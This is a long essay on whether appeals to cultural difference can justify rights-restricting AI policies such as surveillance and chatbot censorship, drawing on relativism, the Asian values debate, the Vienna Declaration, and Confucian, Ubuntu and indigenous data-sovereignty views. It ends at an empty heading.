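# Appeals to cultural difference as a defence of rights violations in AI governance

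## Cultural relativism, value pluralism and universal human rights

To appeal to cultural difference is to defend a policy or product by claiming that the local culture lacks the value at stake or ranks something else above it. In AI governance, governments have made such appeals to defend surveillance systems and limits on what chatbots may discuss, and companies have made them to defend products they alter for a particular market. Some of these appeals reflect real moral differences between societies. Others are pretexts, made by a government or company that has another reason for the measure and does not state it.

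Telling the two apart takes philosophy and law, most of which is older than AI. In 1947, when the United Nations was drafting its declaration of human rights, people were already arguing over whether human rights belong to everyone or only to the cultures that thought of them.

### Three claims about moral difference

Someone who says "our values are different" may mean that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter more than whatever they agree on. Philosophers call this descriptive relativism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Relativism*, 2004). It is an empirical claim that anthropologists or pollsters could in principle confirm or refute.

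Cultural relativism is the view that moral standards, including human rights, bind only within cultures that accept them. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true in one society and false in another, but it is never true independently of a society's standards.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values and that societies may reasonably rank or combine them differently. Privacy, safety, family loyalty and free speech are all worth having, but they conflict, and no formula resolves every conflict. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher most closely associated with pluralism, distinguished it from relativism. A pluralist can criticise a society for ranking values unreasonably or ignoring one altogether, while a relativist can criticise it only for departing from its own code.

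Differences between cultures' moral beliefs do not establish relativism. In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, the philosopher James Rachels (1999) retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what would persuade them to eat their fathers' bodies. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who ate their dead, what would persuade them to burn the bodies. Both groups were horrified. Their disagreement does not show that neither was mistaken. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, and nobody infers from this that the earth has no particular shape.

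A relativist will answer that the earth has a shape people can be wrong about, while morality may have nothing comparable. That may be true, but it is a further premise that needs its own defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most arguments for relativism do include a further premise, which is that reason cannot always resolve fundamental moral disagreements. The arguments depend on that premise, and a survey showing that people in two countries give different answers about privacy does not by itself establish it.

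People also easily overestimate how far values differ. Rachels imagines a people who refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls pass into cows after death. Their neighbours also think it wrong to eat dead relatives, so the two groups disagree about where souls go rather than about values. The philosopher David Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, accepts that societies may act on the same values in different ways because their conditions differ, but records the relativist's reply that this cannot explain every dispute. Disagreements over the moral status of the foetus, or over sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred, look like disagreements about fundamental values.

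Relativism does not always support tolerance, although many people find it attractive because it seems to recommend it. If a society's code settles what is right for that society, then a society whose code favours conquest does right when it conquers. Under relativism, reformers can also accuse their society of failing its own ideals, but they cannot question the ideals themselves. Rachels asks what a South African who doubted apartheid in 1975 should have done. On the relativist account, that person should have checked whether the policy matched the society's moral code.

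### What human rights are in law

Universality is the principle that everyone holds the same human rights, whatever their culture or state, but it does not require societies to be alike. In *Universality, cultural diversity and cultural rights*, her report as UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, Karima Bennoune (2018) compares applying a right in different countries to translating a text, where the words change but the substance has to stay the same. Universality is therefore compatible with value pluralism, but not with cultural relativism, under which a right would cease to apply wherever it lacked acceptance in the local culture.

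The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Bennoune notes that many regard the Declaration, though not a treaty, as a statement of customary international law (rules that bind states through their settled practice) and as an authoritative account of what the UN Charter requires. The Charter is a treaty whose members pledge to act for universal respect for human rights. Two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, turned most of the Declaration into detailed obligations for the states that join them.

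Some rights are absolute. No emergency, majority or tradition can justify torture or slavery, and no government may punish people for opinions they merely hold. Other rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, are qualified. A state may restrict a qualified right if the restriction passes the limitation test: it must be based on law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Surveillance and censorship mainly restrict qualified rights. The law therefore allows a government to cite local conditions in defence of these measures, but the measures must still pass the test.

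States hold the primary human rights duties, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also cover companies. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses, including abuses by businesses, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding infringing them and addressing harms in which they are involved. This responsibility is not a treaty obligation, but it applies wherever a company operates, and a company can fail to meet it while fully complying with local law.

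### The anthropologists' objection

While a UN commission worked on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the commission its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). The board asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings without merely restating the values of Western Europe and America. It offered three principles. First, individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. Second, science has found no way to rank cultures by quality. Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's beliefs will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

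The board bluntly described the history behind its principles. Europeans and Americans had used the doctrine of the "white man's burden" to exploit other peoples and deny millions of them control over their own affairs. The warning's appeal is easy to understand today when a Western government lectures a former colony about rights.

The board's remedy was weaker than its diagnosis. It wanted worldwide standards of freedom based on the idea that a person is free only when living "as his society defines freedom", a definition that suits any government claiming to speak for its society. Writing two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, the board evidently saw this difficulty. It suggested that where a political system shut citizens out of government or set out to conquer weaker peoples, underlying cultural values might move the people to restrain their rulers. This relies on the hope that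 every culture contains such values, and it doesn't help where the underlying values favour conquest. The demand for respect is itself a moral standard, and the board plainly meant it to bind colonial powers whether or not their own cultures agreed.

The American Anthropological Association later reversed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a declaration that starts from the Universal Declaration as a baseline and gives the Association a responsibility to "protest and oppose" when any society denies people the full realization of their humanity. The Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) attributes the 1947 text to Melville Herskovits, writing in a personal capacity, although it appeared under the board's name. The Association has dropped most of the relativism and now holds that human rights are inherent in human existence. It is still concerned about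 colonial power, and adds that no jurisdiction ought to impose its own interpretation of those rights on another.

### The Asian values debate

By the early 1990s governments had taken up the objection. The claim that Asian societies put order, family and community ahead of individual liberty was known as "Asian values". Its best-known champion was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990. He made his case in Tokyo in November 1992, when Japan had just made democracy and human rights criteria for its foreign aid.

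In *Democracy and Human Rights for the World*, Lee (1992) argued that people everywhere want good government, and that what counts as good government depends on what a people value. Much of his speech was about history. Britain abolished extra votes for university graduates and businessmen only in 1948, and the United States suspended the literacy tests that kept black citizens from voting only in 1965. Former colonies had no elections under colonial rule, but were expected to manage full democracy at independence.

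Lee's most concrete example was drug control. Singapore's police could require a urine test from anyone who behaved suspiciously, and anyone who tested positive had to undergo treatment. Lee said that American courts would strike down such a law as an invasion of privacy, and that drug crime flourished in the United States. This is a serious value-pluralist argument, because privacy and safety from drug crime are both real goods and Singapore gave more weight to safety. But Lee also made the relativist claim that American or European standards of the late twentieth century "cannot be universal", and he doubted that a common standard of acceptable behaviour would ever exist. Yet in the same speech he held that governments should treat their own people, including prisoners, humanely, which is itself a common standard.

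The appeal could also extend to basic legal protections. According to Postcolonial Web, a site on postcolonial literature, Lee was willing to suspend habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) and open trial for "known criminals or political agitators", because witnesses were too frightened to testify. When the detainee is a political agitator, the government that ranks order above liberty also benefits from that ranking.

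In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disputed both the economic and the historical claims behind the Asian values argument. Singapore, South Korea and China had grown fast under authoritarian rule, but so had Botswana under democracy, and statistical studies gave no real support to the idea that political rights hold back growth. The policies behind East Asia's success, such as schooling, land reform and openness to trade, did not require authoritarian government. No independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever suffered a substantial famine, whereas the famine of 1958 to 1961 killed between 23 and 30 million people in China.

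Asia held about 60 per cent of the world's population and had no single set of values. The emperor Ashoka had edicts on tolerance carved in stone across India in the third century BC. The Mughal emperor Akbar decreed in the 1590s that nobody should suffer interference on account of religion, while the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe. Even Confucius, supposedly an advocate of obedience, told a disciple who asked how to serve a prince to "tell him the truth even if it offends him". Sen did not claim that these men were democrats. He argued that the modern idea of equal liberty has components, such as the worth of personal freedom and its extension to everybody, and that before the Enlightenment both Asian and Western writers had some of them and lacked others, as Aristotle did when he valued freedom but denied it to women and slaves.

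Sen's historical evidence, including Ashoka's edicts, refutes the claim that liberty is foreign to Asia. It does not show how people in Singapore in 1992 would have weighed privacy against drug crime, and Lee could have accepted all of the history and still kept his urine tests. Sen's broader argument is that the rights in dispute belong to Asians, so neither the West's record nor its hypocrisy can cancel what a person in Asia may claim against an Asian government.

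Some Asians were making that claim themselves. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had once sentenced to death and who later became president, replied to Lee in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994. Lee had advised Americans not to foist their system on other societies, and Kim took this to imply that democracy would not work in East Asia. His reply, *Is Culture Destiny?*, called the idea of anti-democratic Asian values a myth.

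### Bangkok, Vienna and paragraph 5

Diplomats had disputed the same question in 1993. That spring, Asian ministers and officials met in Bangkok to prepare for the UN's World Conference on Human Rights, due in Vienna in June. The text they produced, the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), only partly supports the common view of it as the charter of Asian values. In paragraph 7 the governments stressed the universality of all human rights and agreed that "no violation of human rights can be justified". They also insisted on non-interference in internal affairs and opposed making development aid conditional on human rights. In paragraph 8 they recognized that human rights are universal in nature, but said states must consider them within an evolving process of norm-setting, "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" and of differing historical, cultural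 and religious backgrounds.

At Vienna, as Sen recounts, Singapore's foreign minister warned against using universalism to "deny or mask the reality of diversity", and China's delegation worked to secure room for regional differences (China has since pressed respect for national sovereignty in its diplomacy on AI). They got their phrase. Paragraph 5 of the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) opens by affirming that all human rights are universal, and its last sentence has two halves:

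- **The particularities clause:** the subordinate half, which begins with "while" and accepts that states must bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion.
- **The state-duty clause:** the main half, which obliges states to uphold every human right and fundamental freedom, "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems".

The Bangkok Declaration put universality in a "while" clause, as a concession, and qualified its main statement with national and regional particularities. The Vienna Declaration reversed this, making the particularities the concession and the duty of states to protect human rights the main statement. Anyone who quotes only the particularities clause presents a concession as a rule and omits the words "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems", which stop culture from serving as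 an exemption. Bennoune objects to such selective citation because it misrepresents how cultural rights relate to universal ones. A state can use the particularities clause to guide how it fulfils a right, including in what language, through which institutions and with what priorities, but not to decide whether it owes the right at all.

Under paragraph 10 of the Vienna Declaration, governments may not cite a lack of development to justify curtailing internationally recognized rights, which counters the argument that prosperity must come first. Under paragraph 4, human rights are a legitimate concern of the international community, which limits the appeal to non-interference. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, so its force depends on the Charter and the covenants behind it.

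Western governments seek exemptions too, usually by citing sovereignty or markets. The forms of relativism Bennoune identifies include refusing to recognize economic and social rights as rights at all, tolerating extreme poverty in the name of markets, and misusing national sovereignty to escape scrutiny. She also condemns the United States' withdrawal from the Human Rights Council in 2018. John Bolton, the US national security adviser at the time, explained the withdrawal as a rejection of the notion that multilateral organizations could judge "representative Governments like the US".

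AI makes this older dispute more consequential in two ways. Automated monitoring lets a government that ranks order above privacy watch everyone all the time, without an officer first having to suspect them. And when a whole population gets its answers from a few language models, whoever controls those answers can impose one interpretation of the local culture on millions of people, including those who disagree with it.

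## The argument from cultural difference and where it can fail

### Wong's two forms of the appeal

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2020) extended the older dispute about relativism to AI governance. He worried about "malignant actors" who ignore an ethical value, or justify violating it, by deferring to the local culture. They can claim that people in that culture lack the value, for example that they have never cared about privacy, or that they hold a conflicting one, for example that state intervention is good.

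A minister who defends surveillance by saying that their culture doesn't value privacy makes a stronger claim than one who says that safety outranks privacy, but does less to justify surveillance. If people don't care about privacy, that removes one objection to surveillance without giving a reason for it, so the minister usually has to add a positive value such as public safety. The minister also has to accept cultural relativism, whereas ranking safety above privacy requires only value pluralism.

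Singapore's government made a claim about conflicting values in its 1991 official statement *Shared Values*, which called an emphasis on the community "a key survival value for Singapore". *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li, 2004) places the statement within the Asian values argument, whose supporters also cited violent crime, family breakdown and homelessness as evidence against Western individualism. The claim that individualism causes these problems is about cause and effect, so crime figures could count against it.

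Pak-Hang Wong also criticised advocates of a human rights approach to AI, who want to judge AI systems by a framework that is universal and enforceable everywhere. He thought they had neglected cultural difference or left out its implications, although human rights theorists had long discussed it. This is true of some advocates, such as Donahoe and Metzger, who argued in 2019 that the existing framework suited AI and already had "wide global legitimacy". A government that appeals to its culture disputes that legitimacy. But the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha had already rebutted the complaint that human rights are too Western and too individualistic. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) summarised her paper, *Beyond a Human Rights Based Approach To AI Governance*, in April 2020, some months before Wong's article came out. Later advocates have started from the problem of cultural difference.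 *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) criticises AI researchers for assuming a consensus on values that a pluralistic world does not have, and proposes human rights as the common ground.

Pak-Hang Wong argued that a human rights approach needs cultural values, for both philosophical and instrumental reasons. Philosophically, the approach is incomplete until its advocates explain what part culture plays in it, or why it plays none. An advocate who only repeats that rights are universal has no reply to a government that agrees but adds that local values determine what each right requires.

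The instrumental reason is that the approach may not apply straightforwardly in "non-Western" contexts (his quotation marks). Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, endorses the criticism and warns that governments may block the enforcement of AI rules they see as colonialism by other means. The Carnegie Council, in *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), had made the same point more hopefully, arguing that a conception of rights drawn from the norms of many cultures would be easier to enforce. Easier enforcement is a good reason to implement a right in local terms, as the Vienna Declaration allows, but a privacy rule does not protect people if a government accepts it only after removing its substance.

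Pak-Hang Wong returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*. He held that the old complaint that human rights fail to accommodate local values applies equally to AI, and he outlined possible responses and open questions.

### Four premises

An appeal to cultural difference usually comes as a single sentence, such as "our people put safety before privacy". As a full argument it has four premises:

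1. This society holds value V.
2. V should settle the matter here.
3. The claimant speaks for the society.
4. This measure serves V.

When the opening premise is that the culture lacks a value, the rest of the argument depends on whatever positive value the claimant adds.

The claimant's standing matters because outsiders mostly take the claimant's word for what a society values, and because somebody has to have the authority to rank values on everyone else's behalf. It would hardly matter who made the claim if everyone knew that the society held the value, that the value ought to prevail and that the measure served it.

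The appeal fails if any of its premises is false. The measure may still have another defence, and the claimant may have made an honest mistake, so a failed appeal is not necessarily a pretext.

Suppose a country's interior ministry installs cameras in stations and markets, and lets police match any face against the national identity register without a warrant. When foreign critics object, the minister replies that people in this country put the safety of the community before the privacy of the individual, and that requiring a warrant is a foreign idea.

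### Whether the society holds the value

The best support for a claim of cultural difference is evidence that nobody produced to defend the claim: older laws, court decisions, customs that people still follow, and surveys that people could answer without fear. The standard in the Carnegie Council article is a living tradition, one that "still has relevance for contemporary individuals". A passage from a classical text does not show what people today think about surveillance cameras.

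Claimants often cite their own declarations instead. *Shared Values* shows what Singapore's government wanted citizens to value, and it leaves open whether they did.

Behaviour can also mislead about whether people value privacy. In early March 2026 people in major Chinese cities rushed to install OpenClaw, an AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, and Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi brought out similar products. *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (Global Voices, 2026) attributed the rush to government policy and people's anxiety about falling behind, and described users feeding in their data with no idea who controlled it. People who act under pressure, or without knowing what they are giving away, have not shown that they don't care about privacy. China's AI laws also provide for transparency and consumer protection, and its national committee on AI governance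 lists respect for privacy among its principles. These are official texts too, so they prove little about public opinion, but they make it hard for Chinese officials to say that the idea of privacy is foreign.

In the interior ministry's survey of the invented country, four out of five people agreed that "police should use modern technology to keep our streets safe". This is decent evidence that they value safety, but the question did not mention warrants. The country's criminal code, which its own parliament wrote decades ago, requires a warrant before police search a home or open a letter. This contradicts the ministry's claim that people there do not value privacy.

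### Whether the value should settle the matter

People can sincerely hold a value without always wanting it to take priority over other values. Value pluralism offers the strongest support for giving it priority, because people who have to live with a ranking of values have a good claim to choose it. The history of colonial imposition that troubled the anthropologists in 1947 strengthens that claim. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that global AI rules could become another such imposition if people in the global South have no part in writing them.

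Local arrangements also sometimes work better. The UN's *Study of the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee on promoting human rights* (2012) cites a finding that bringing indigenous customary law into formal legal systems helped countries handle justice more effectively, particularly in civil and family matters.

The common mistake is to infer a verdict on a particular case from a general ranking of values. Someone who ranks health above pleasure may still eat cake, and someone who ranks safety above privacy need not give up all privacy for a small gain in safety. Many values can also support either side of a dispute. Coeckelbergh reports a complaint by Rueda and colleagues that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

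Communal values can also support individual rights, though governments often set the two against each other. At a Human Rights Council panel on violence against people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, South Africa's ambassador invoked the African doctrine of Ubuntu. The ambassador summed it up as "I am because you are" and drew from it a responsibility to protect one another. In this case, the doctrine supported protecting people whom many in their communities reject.

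No survey can settle whether a value ought to prevail, but we can examine how a society weighs the same two values in similar cases and ask the claimant when the other value would take priority. In the invented country, police need a warrant to search a house even when they are looking for a violent criminal, so safety does not always come first there. The ministry can reasonably reply that a bedroom is hidden, whereas any passer-by can see a face in a market. But a constable who sees a stranger in the market does not learn her name or where she was last Tuesday, while a camera linked to the identity register can supply both. The two sides are now arguing about what the technology does, which has little to do with the country's culture.

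### Who speaks for the society

Governments have some standing to speak for their societies. They negotiate treaties on behalf of the state, and a government that has won a free election can claim to know something about what voters want. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives the state a duty to promote and protect "morals and traditional values recognized by the community". That wording supports governments up to a point, since the community has to recognize the values. A company has less standing, because its customers bought a service and did not choose the company to represent them.

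Diplomats at the UN argued over this issue around 2011 and 2012, when Russia sponsored a series of Human Rights Council resolutions on the "traditional values of humankind". In *'Traditional Values' code for human rights abuse?* (2012), Human Rights Watch called the third resolution an immediate threat to the rights of vulnerable groups, including women and LGBT people. The 2011 resolution had asked the Advisory Committee, the Council's expert body, to study how a better understanding of traditional values could promote human rights. According to Human Rights First's *Traditional values*, the Committee's first draft praised such values wholeheartedly without acknowledging that some violate human rights. Many delegations and campaign groups objected, and the Committee produced another draft.

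The final study reads very differently. In paragraph 40, the Committee noted that ideas of "traditional values" are subjective and depend heavily on who holds power. People who benefit most from the status quo are more likely to appeal to tradition and to speak on its behalf. The most marginalized people have the most to lose when tradition becomes the standard. The Committee also observed that people who invoke tradition to keep things as they are overlook how traditions have always changed.

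This finding is expert judgement, and the Committee did not count who appeals to tradition or how often. A claim can also be true when the person making it has an interest in it. For example, a village chief who profits from a custom may describe it accurately. The finding therefore justifies looking for a second witness rather than dismissing the claim.

People who could give a second account of a society's values may be hard to find. The Committee noted that people who challenge gender roles that others defend as traditional are at particular risk of violence, and that victims of such rights violations often belong to groups with no power to shape the dominant account of their society's values. Where speaking up is dangerous, silence is weak evidence of consent, and the same fear can lead people to state views they do not hold, in public or to pollsters (preference falsification).

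Sincere agreement can also be poor evidence. The Committee cited a UN expert's account of a country where master-slave relationships persisted and many indigenous people had absorbed the attitudes that sustained them. Critics should use this argument sparingly, because if they could dismiss every agreement as the product of domination, no claimant could ever prove anything about a culture. The argument is strongest where people have had no real chance to hear of an alternative or try one.

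Bennoune asks readers to recognize "the diversity of diversities", within human groups as well as between them. She points out that women, minorities and freethinkers have suffered abuse inside their own groups. In law, they still belong to the culture when they object. The Advisory Committee relied on an earlier UN report to say that cultural rights include the rights to stay out of a tradition and to renegotiate it.

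Even so, a powerful group can make its own selection of customs look like the whole culture. The philosopher Uma Narayan analysed how this happens in her 1998 article *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History*. She warned that feminists who had learned not to generalize about "all women" risked generalizing about "Indian women" or "Muslim women" instead, as though each culture were a sealed package with fixed contents. She argued that some forms of cultural relativism rely on the same picture. One mechanism she identified is selective labelling, in which people with social power describe the changes they like as compatible with the culture and the changes they dislike as a betrayal of it. After enough repetition, people take the selected values for the culture's essence, and most forget that anyone selected them.

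Outsiders also oversimplify cultures. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp argues that the widespread belief that minority and Third World cultures oppress women more than Western culture does comes partly from the history of colonialism. She argues that critics who treat subordination as integral only to certain cultures hide the other forces that affect women's lives. Scholars who want to be respectful can do the same. Coeckelbergh asks for more sensitivity to cultural difference, but his example, which contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia, leaves out Europeans who want more policing and East Asians who want less.

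Cultures are still real, since people can share a language, institutions and an upbringing while disagreeing about what these require of them. A claim about what most of them think can be true, as long as the person making it presents it as a claim about a majority and does not treat the minority as foreigners.

One can test the claimant's standing by asking whether people can safely contradict the claimant, whether the people the measure will harm had a say, and what happened to those who objected. The same questions apply to Western claimants and to critics of a government. An American company that says its compatriots prefer free speech to safeguards is speaking for many people who never asked it to. An exiled dissident or an international campaign group may also have few supporters in the country concerned.

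The minister in the invented country won a seat in a fair election. Before installing the cameras, the ministry consulted police chiefs and a council of religious elders, but not the traders in the capital's largest market, most of whom belong to an ethnic minority and now pass a dozen cameras on their way to work. The traders' association and the national bar have since petitioned for a warrant rule, and the minister has dismissed the petition as the work of people under foreign influence. Yet the ministry calls its imported face recognition software modernization and the warrant an alien custom, though warrants have been in the criminal code for decades. This is the kind of selective labelling Narayan described. The government may still decide the policy, since it won the election, but it cannot present the traders and lawyers as outsiders to the society it claims to speak for.

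### Whether the measure serves the value

A claimant may be right about everything so far and still defend a measure that does little for the value it is meant to protect. The best support for the measure is evidence that it works, together with a reason to think that a milder one would not work as well. In Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights*, Donahoe proposes questions about tracking technology that closely follow the limitation test, including whether a less intrusive option exists. These questions make sense even to someone who accepts the claimant's ranking of values, because a person who cares about safety above all has no reason to want surveillance that makes nobody safer.

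Sometimes a claimant avoids the test by choosing a value so broad that any measure would serve it. An example from Pak-Hang Wong's article is "State intervention is good". Every act of the state is an intervention, so this value would justify both warrantless face recognition and a law against it. "Harmony" and "innovation" can be almost as broad. The remedy is to ask what the value is supposed to achieve in this case and what result would show that the measure had failed.

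The interior ministry answers that cameras help police to find kidnapped children. If they do, this supports face recognition, but critics had objected to the missing warrant, so the ministry has to show that waiting for a judge would lead to deaths. It might be able to, if judges take two days to answer and most kidnappers cross the border within one. But if police logged 10,000 searches in the first year, and 40 concerned missing children while 6,000 concerned people who had attended a strike, then protecting children, the value that the minister cited, explains very little of what the police are doing.

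A narrower rule would be easier to defend. When a child is missing, police could search without a warrant for the first 24 hours, and a judge would review every such search within the week. The ministry could honestly justify this rule by pointing to the weight that people in the country give to safety. A neighbouring country where judges can be reached by telephone at night could reasonably require a warrant every time.

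## Real differences in how societies understand rights and AI

Ministers who want to avoid a warrant appeal to culture, but so do Indigenous peoples, African ethicists and Confucian philosophers, often to argue that the usual AI rules protect too little. Some of these critics have worked out what they would require instead.

### The charge that AI ethics is Western

Most published AI principles name the same few values, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Critics object less to these values than to who decides what they mean. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 AI experts in ten countries. One in Ghana complained that content moderators apply their own rules about nudity to a country with different customs and laws. One in Bangladesh said that AI systems make no allowance for women who cover their faces. One in Zambia described the attitude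 behind such rules as "If it aligns with Western values, then it's good."

The case for deference starts from complaints like these. People who live with a rule usually know more about its effects than the people who wrote it, and they are the ones harmed when it is wrong. They also have reason to doubt outsiders who call a standard universal, given the colonial history that troubled the anthropologists in 1947. The legal scholar Makau Mutua placed the human rights movement itself in "the historical continuum of the Eurocentric colonial project". Interviewees described present-day grounds for suspicion as well, including companies that take people's data without consent, have local workers label violent material without protection, and design the finished products elsewhere.

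But an idea can apply outside the place where it began. In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*, the political scientist Jack Donnelly (2007) accepts that human rights ideas first developed in the modern West, but denies that they grew out of anything deep in Western culture. Medieval Europeans would have abhorred equal legal and political rights for all human beings. The ideas arose when markets and centralized states broke up the communities that people had relied on and left families to face new economic and political threats alone. Markets and states have since spread almost everywhere, so people in Nairobi or Dhaka now have much the same reasons as people in London to want protection from them.

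AI principles from different regions also have a good deal in common. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, examined a database of more than 100 sets of principles from governments, companies and research institutes, including Chinese, Japanese and European ones. He found that they converge on themes such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. This finding rests on his own reading of the database's keywords, and he notes that many of the documents echo one another, so some of the agreement may be imitation. Governments can also mean different things by the same word, such as "privacy".

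The charge of parochialism is therefore weak against the rights themselves, but much stronger against rules that treat one society's way of protecting people, such as individual consent, as the only way. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) explains that the language of rights is unusual because it makes a protection belong to a person, rather as property does. Every society holds that killing is wrong, at least in some circumstances, but someone with "a right to life" also has a part in enforcing that protection and can in principle waive it. Taylor traces the prominence of this idea to medieval European law and to seventeenth-century philosophers, who imagined individuals with natural rights agreeing to form a society.

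An app that asks a user to click "I agree" before it copies her contact list follows the same pattern. The app treats her privacy as something she owns and may give away, but it doesn't ask for consent from the friends and relatives on the list, whose privacy is also affected.

### A Confucian standard for AI

Technology companies often promise to use AI for good. Tencent, one of China's largest, made "Tech for Good" part of its mission in 2019, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook have run similar programmes. Critics object that engineers rarely say whose good they mean or who will lose out. Liberal societies find these questions hard to answer because their citizens disagree about what a good life is. Pak-Hang Wong (2021), in *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong*, argues that Confucian philosophy can answer them.

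*Datong*, or "Grand Union", is the ideal society of Confucian thought. Its people care for other people's parents and children as well as their own, and they provide for widows, orphans and the sick. Wong draws three requirements from it for AI projects:

- **Public-centred:** the good of the general public has to justify the project, and the interests of a particular group cannot.
- **Care-centric:** the people behind it must act out of care for everyone, without seeking advantage for themselves or their company.
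- **Transformative:** it must change the people and social conditions that gave rise to the problem, as well as treating the symptoms.

Wong applied these ideas to China's Health Code. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Chinese government worked with Tencent, Alibaba and other companies on phone apps that gave each person a green, amber or red code, which the authorities could use to restrict that person's movements. Wong thought the system would be public-centred if it served only public health and had enough safeguards against mission creep, the gradual spread of a system to other uses. It would be care-centric if the authorities helped the people they confined and were open about their reasons and how the system worked. He left open whether it was transformative, because the codes might make people more responsible or more distrustful of one another.

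A rule based on Wong's model would forbid officials from using health data for any other purpose, as many privacy laws already try to do. It would also require whoever issues a red code to look after the person who receives it. Privacy law rarely imposes that duty, because it mainly governs who may see the data.

In Confucian ethics, how people do things also matters. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, Wong quotes Confucius's complaint that people think they have done their duty by feeding their parents, although they feed their dogs and horses too. A care robot that brings an old man his meals on time could pass every safety test and still fall short of this standard. A regulator who took this seriously would ask how the robot changes the way his family and carers treat him.

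Wong is careful to say that his argument is philosophical. He does not claim that Chinese policy in fact rests on Confucian values, or that Chinese people support it because they hold them. The caution matters because, as the political theorist Daniel Bell (2026) observes in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, China's political system increasingly seeks legitimacy by drawing on the Confucian tradition. But critics of state control can draw on the tradition as well. Dellios and Ferguson, in *The Confucian Counsellor*, set Confucian values against AI "with Legalist characteristics", which they describe as a means of engineering and controlling society. (The Legalists were ancient Chinese thinkers who relied on strict laws and punishments.)

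The weakest point in Wong's account is its certainty about the social good, which is also what makes it attractive. On his reading, Confucians deny that the social good is deeply contested, which suits any authority that claims to know what that good is. The classical passage on *datong* also says that men had their work and women had their homes. Somebody has to decide which parts of the ideal still hold, and people who disagree about the role of women will disagree about that too.

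### Privacy that belongs to more than one person

Ubuntu, the African doctrine that South Africa's ambassador invoked at the UN, leads to a different view of privacy. If people become who they are through their relationships, information about one person is often also about others. Oguine and colleagues cite a growing literature that applies Ubuntu to AI. Their interviewees described families and communities deciding together what to share, considering the well-being and reputation of the whole group. The interviewees also rejected the assumption that marginalized communities do not value privacy.

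Suppose a lending app reads a borrower's contacts and messages her relatives when she misses a payment. She agreed to this when she installed the app, so the company has a defence under a rule based on individual consent. It has no defence under a relational rule, because her relatives' standing was also at stake and they agreed to nothing. A relational rule would require companies to count harm to families and communities when they assess a product's risks, and would allow the relatives to complain themselves.

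Group privacy can also be used against the group's own members. A man might cite the family's privacy to stop his wife from reporting his violence, or to justify reading her messages. A relational rule can avoid this by adding the group's protection to the individual's rather than replacing it. The lending app would then need the borrower's consent and would still have to leave her relatives alone, and her husband would gain no power over her phone. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same limit in law, where cultural freedom has to coexist with equality, non-discrimination and respect for human dignity.

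Indigenous peoples have developed the collective claim furthest. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that an indigenous people should govern data about its members, lands, language and knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of indigenous researchers and advocates, set out a widely used version in 2019, the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
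- **Authority to control:** they should decide how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data must show how their work supports indigenous self-determination.
- **Ethics:** indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should come first at every stage of the work.

The CARE principles responded to a movement for open data, whose supporters wanted scientific data to be easy to find and reuse but said little about who had power over it. Following the principles would greatly change how AI developers obtain and use data. A company that wants to train speech recognition on recordings of a threatened language would ordinarily ask each speaker or the copyright owner for permission, or might simply download whatever was online. Under the principles, it would have to negotiate with the people's own institutions, which could refuse, ask for a share of the benefits or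 rule out certain uses, such as identifying callers for the police. Oguine and colleagues warn that consulting a community without giving it a veto may only help outsiders extract more from it.

Indigenous peoples can claim authority over their data under human rights, without needing an exemption from them. As Kriebitz and colleagues point out, the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to take part in cultural life, and cultural rights have a collective side that includes a community's right to preserve its heritage and hand it on. The UN's declaration on indigenous peoples adds a right to set their own priorities for development. Indigenous peoples usually claim authority over their data against states as well as companies, so a government can't use the argument to justify its own control over them. The CARE principles place this authority with indigenous peoples, but each people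 still has to settle who exercises it, which is difficult when its members live in many places and may recognize rival leaders.

### Fourteen interviews in ten countries

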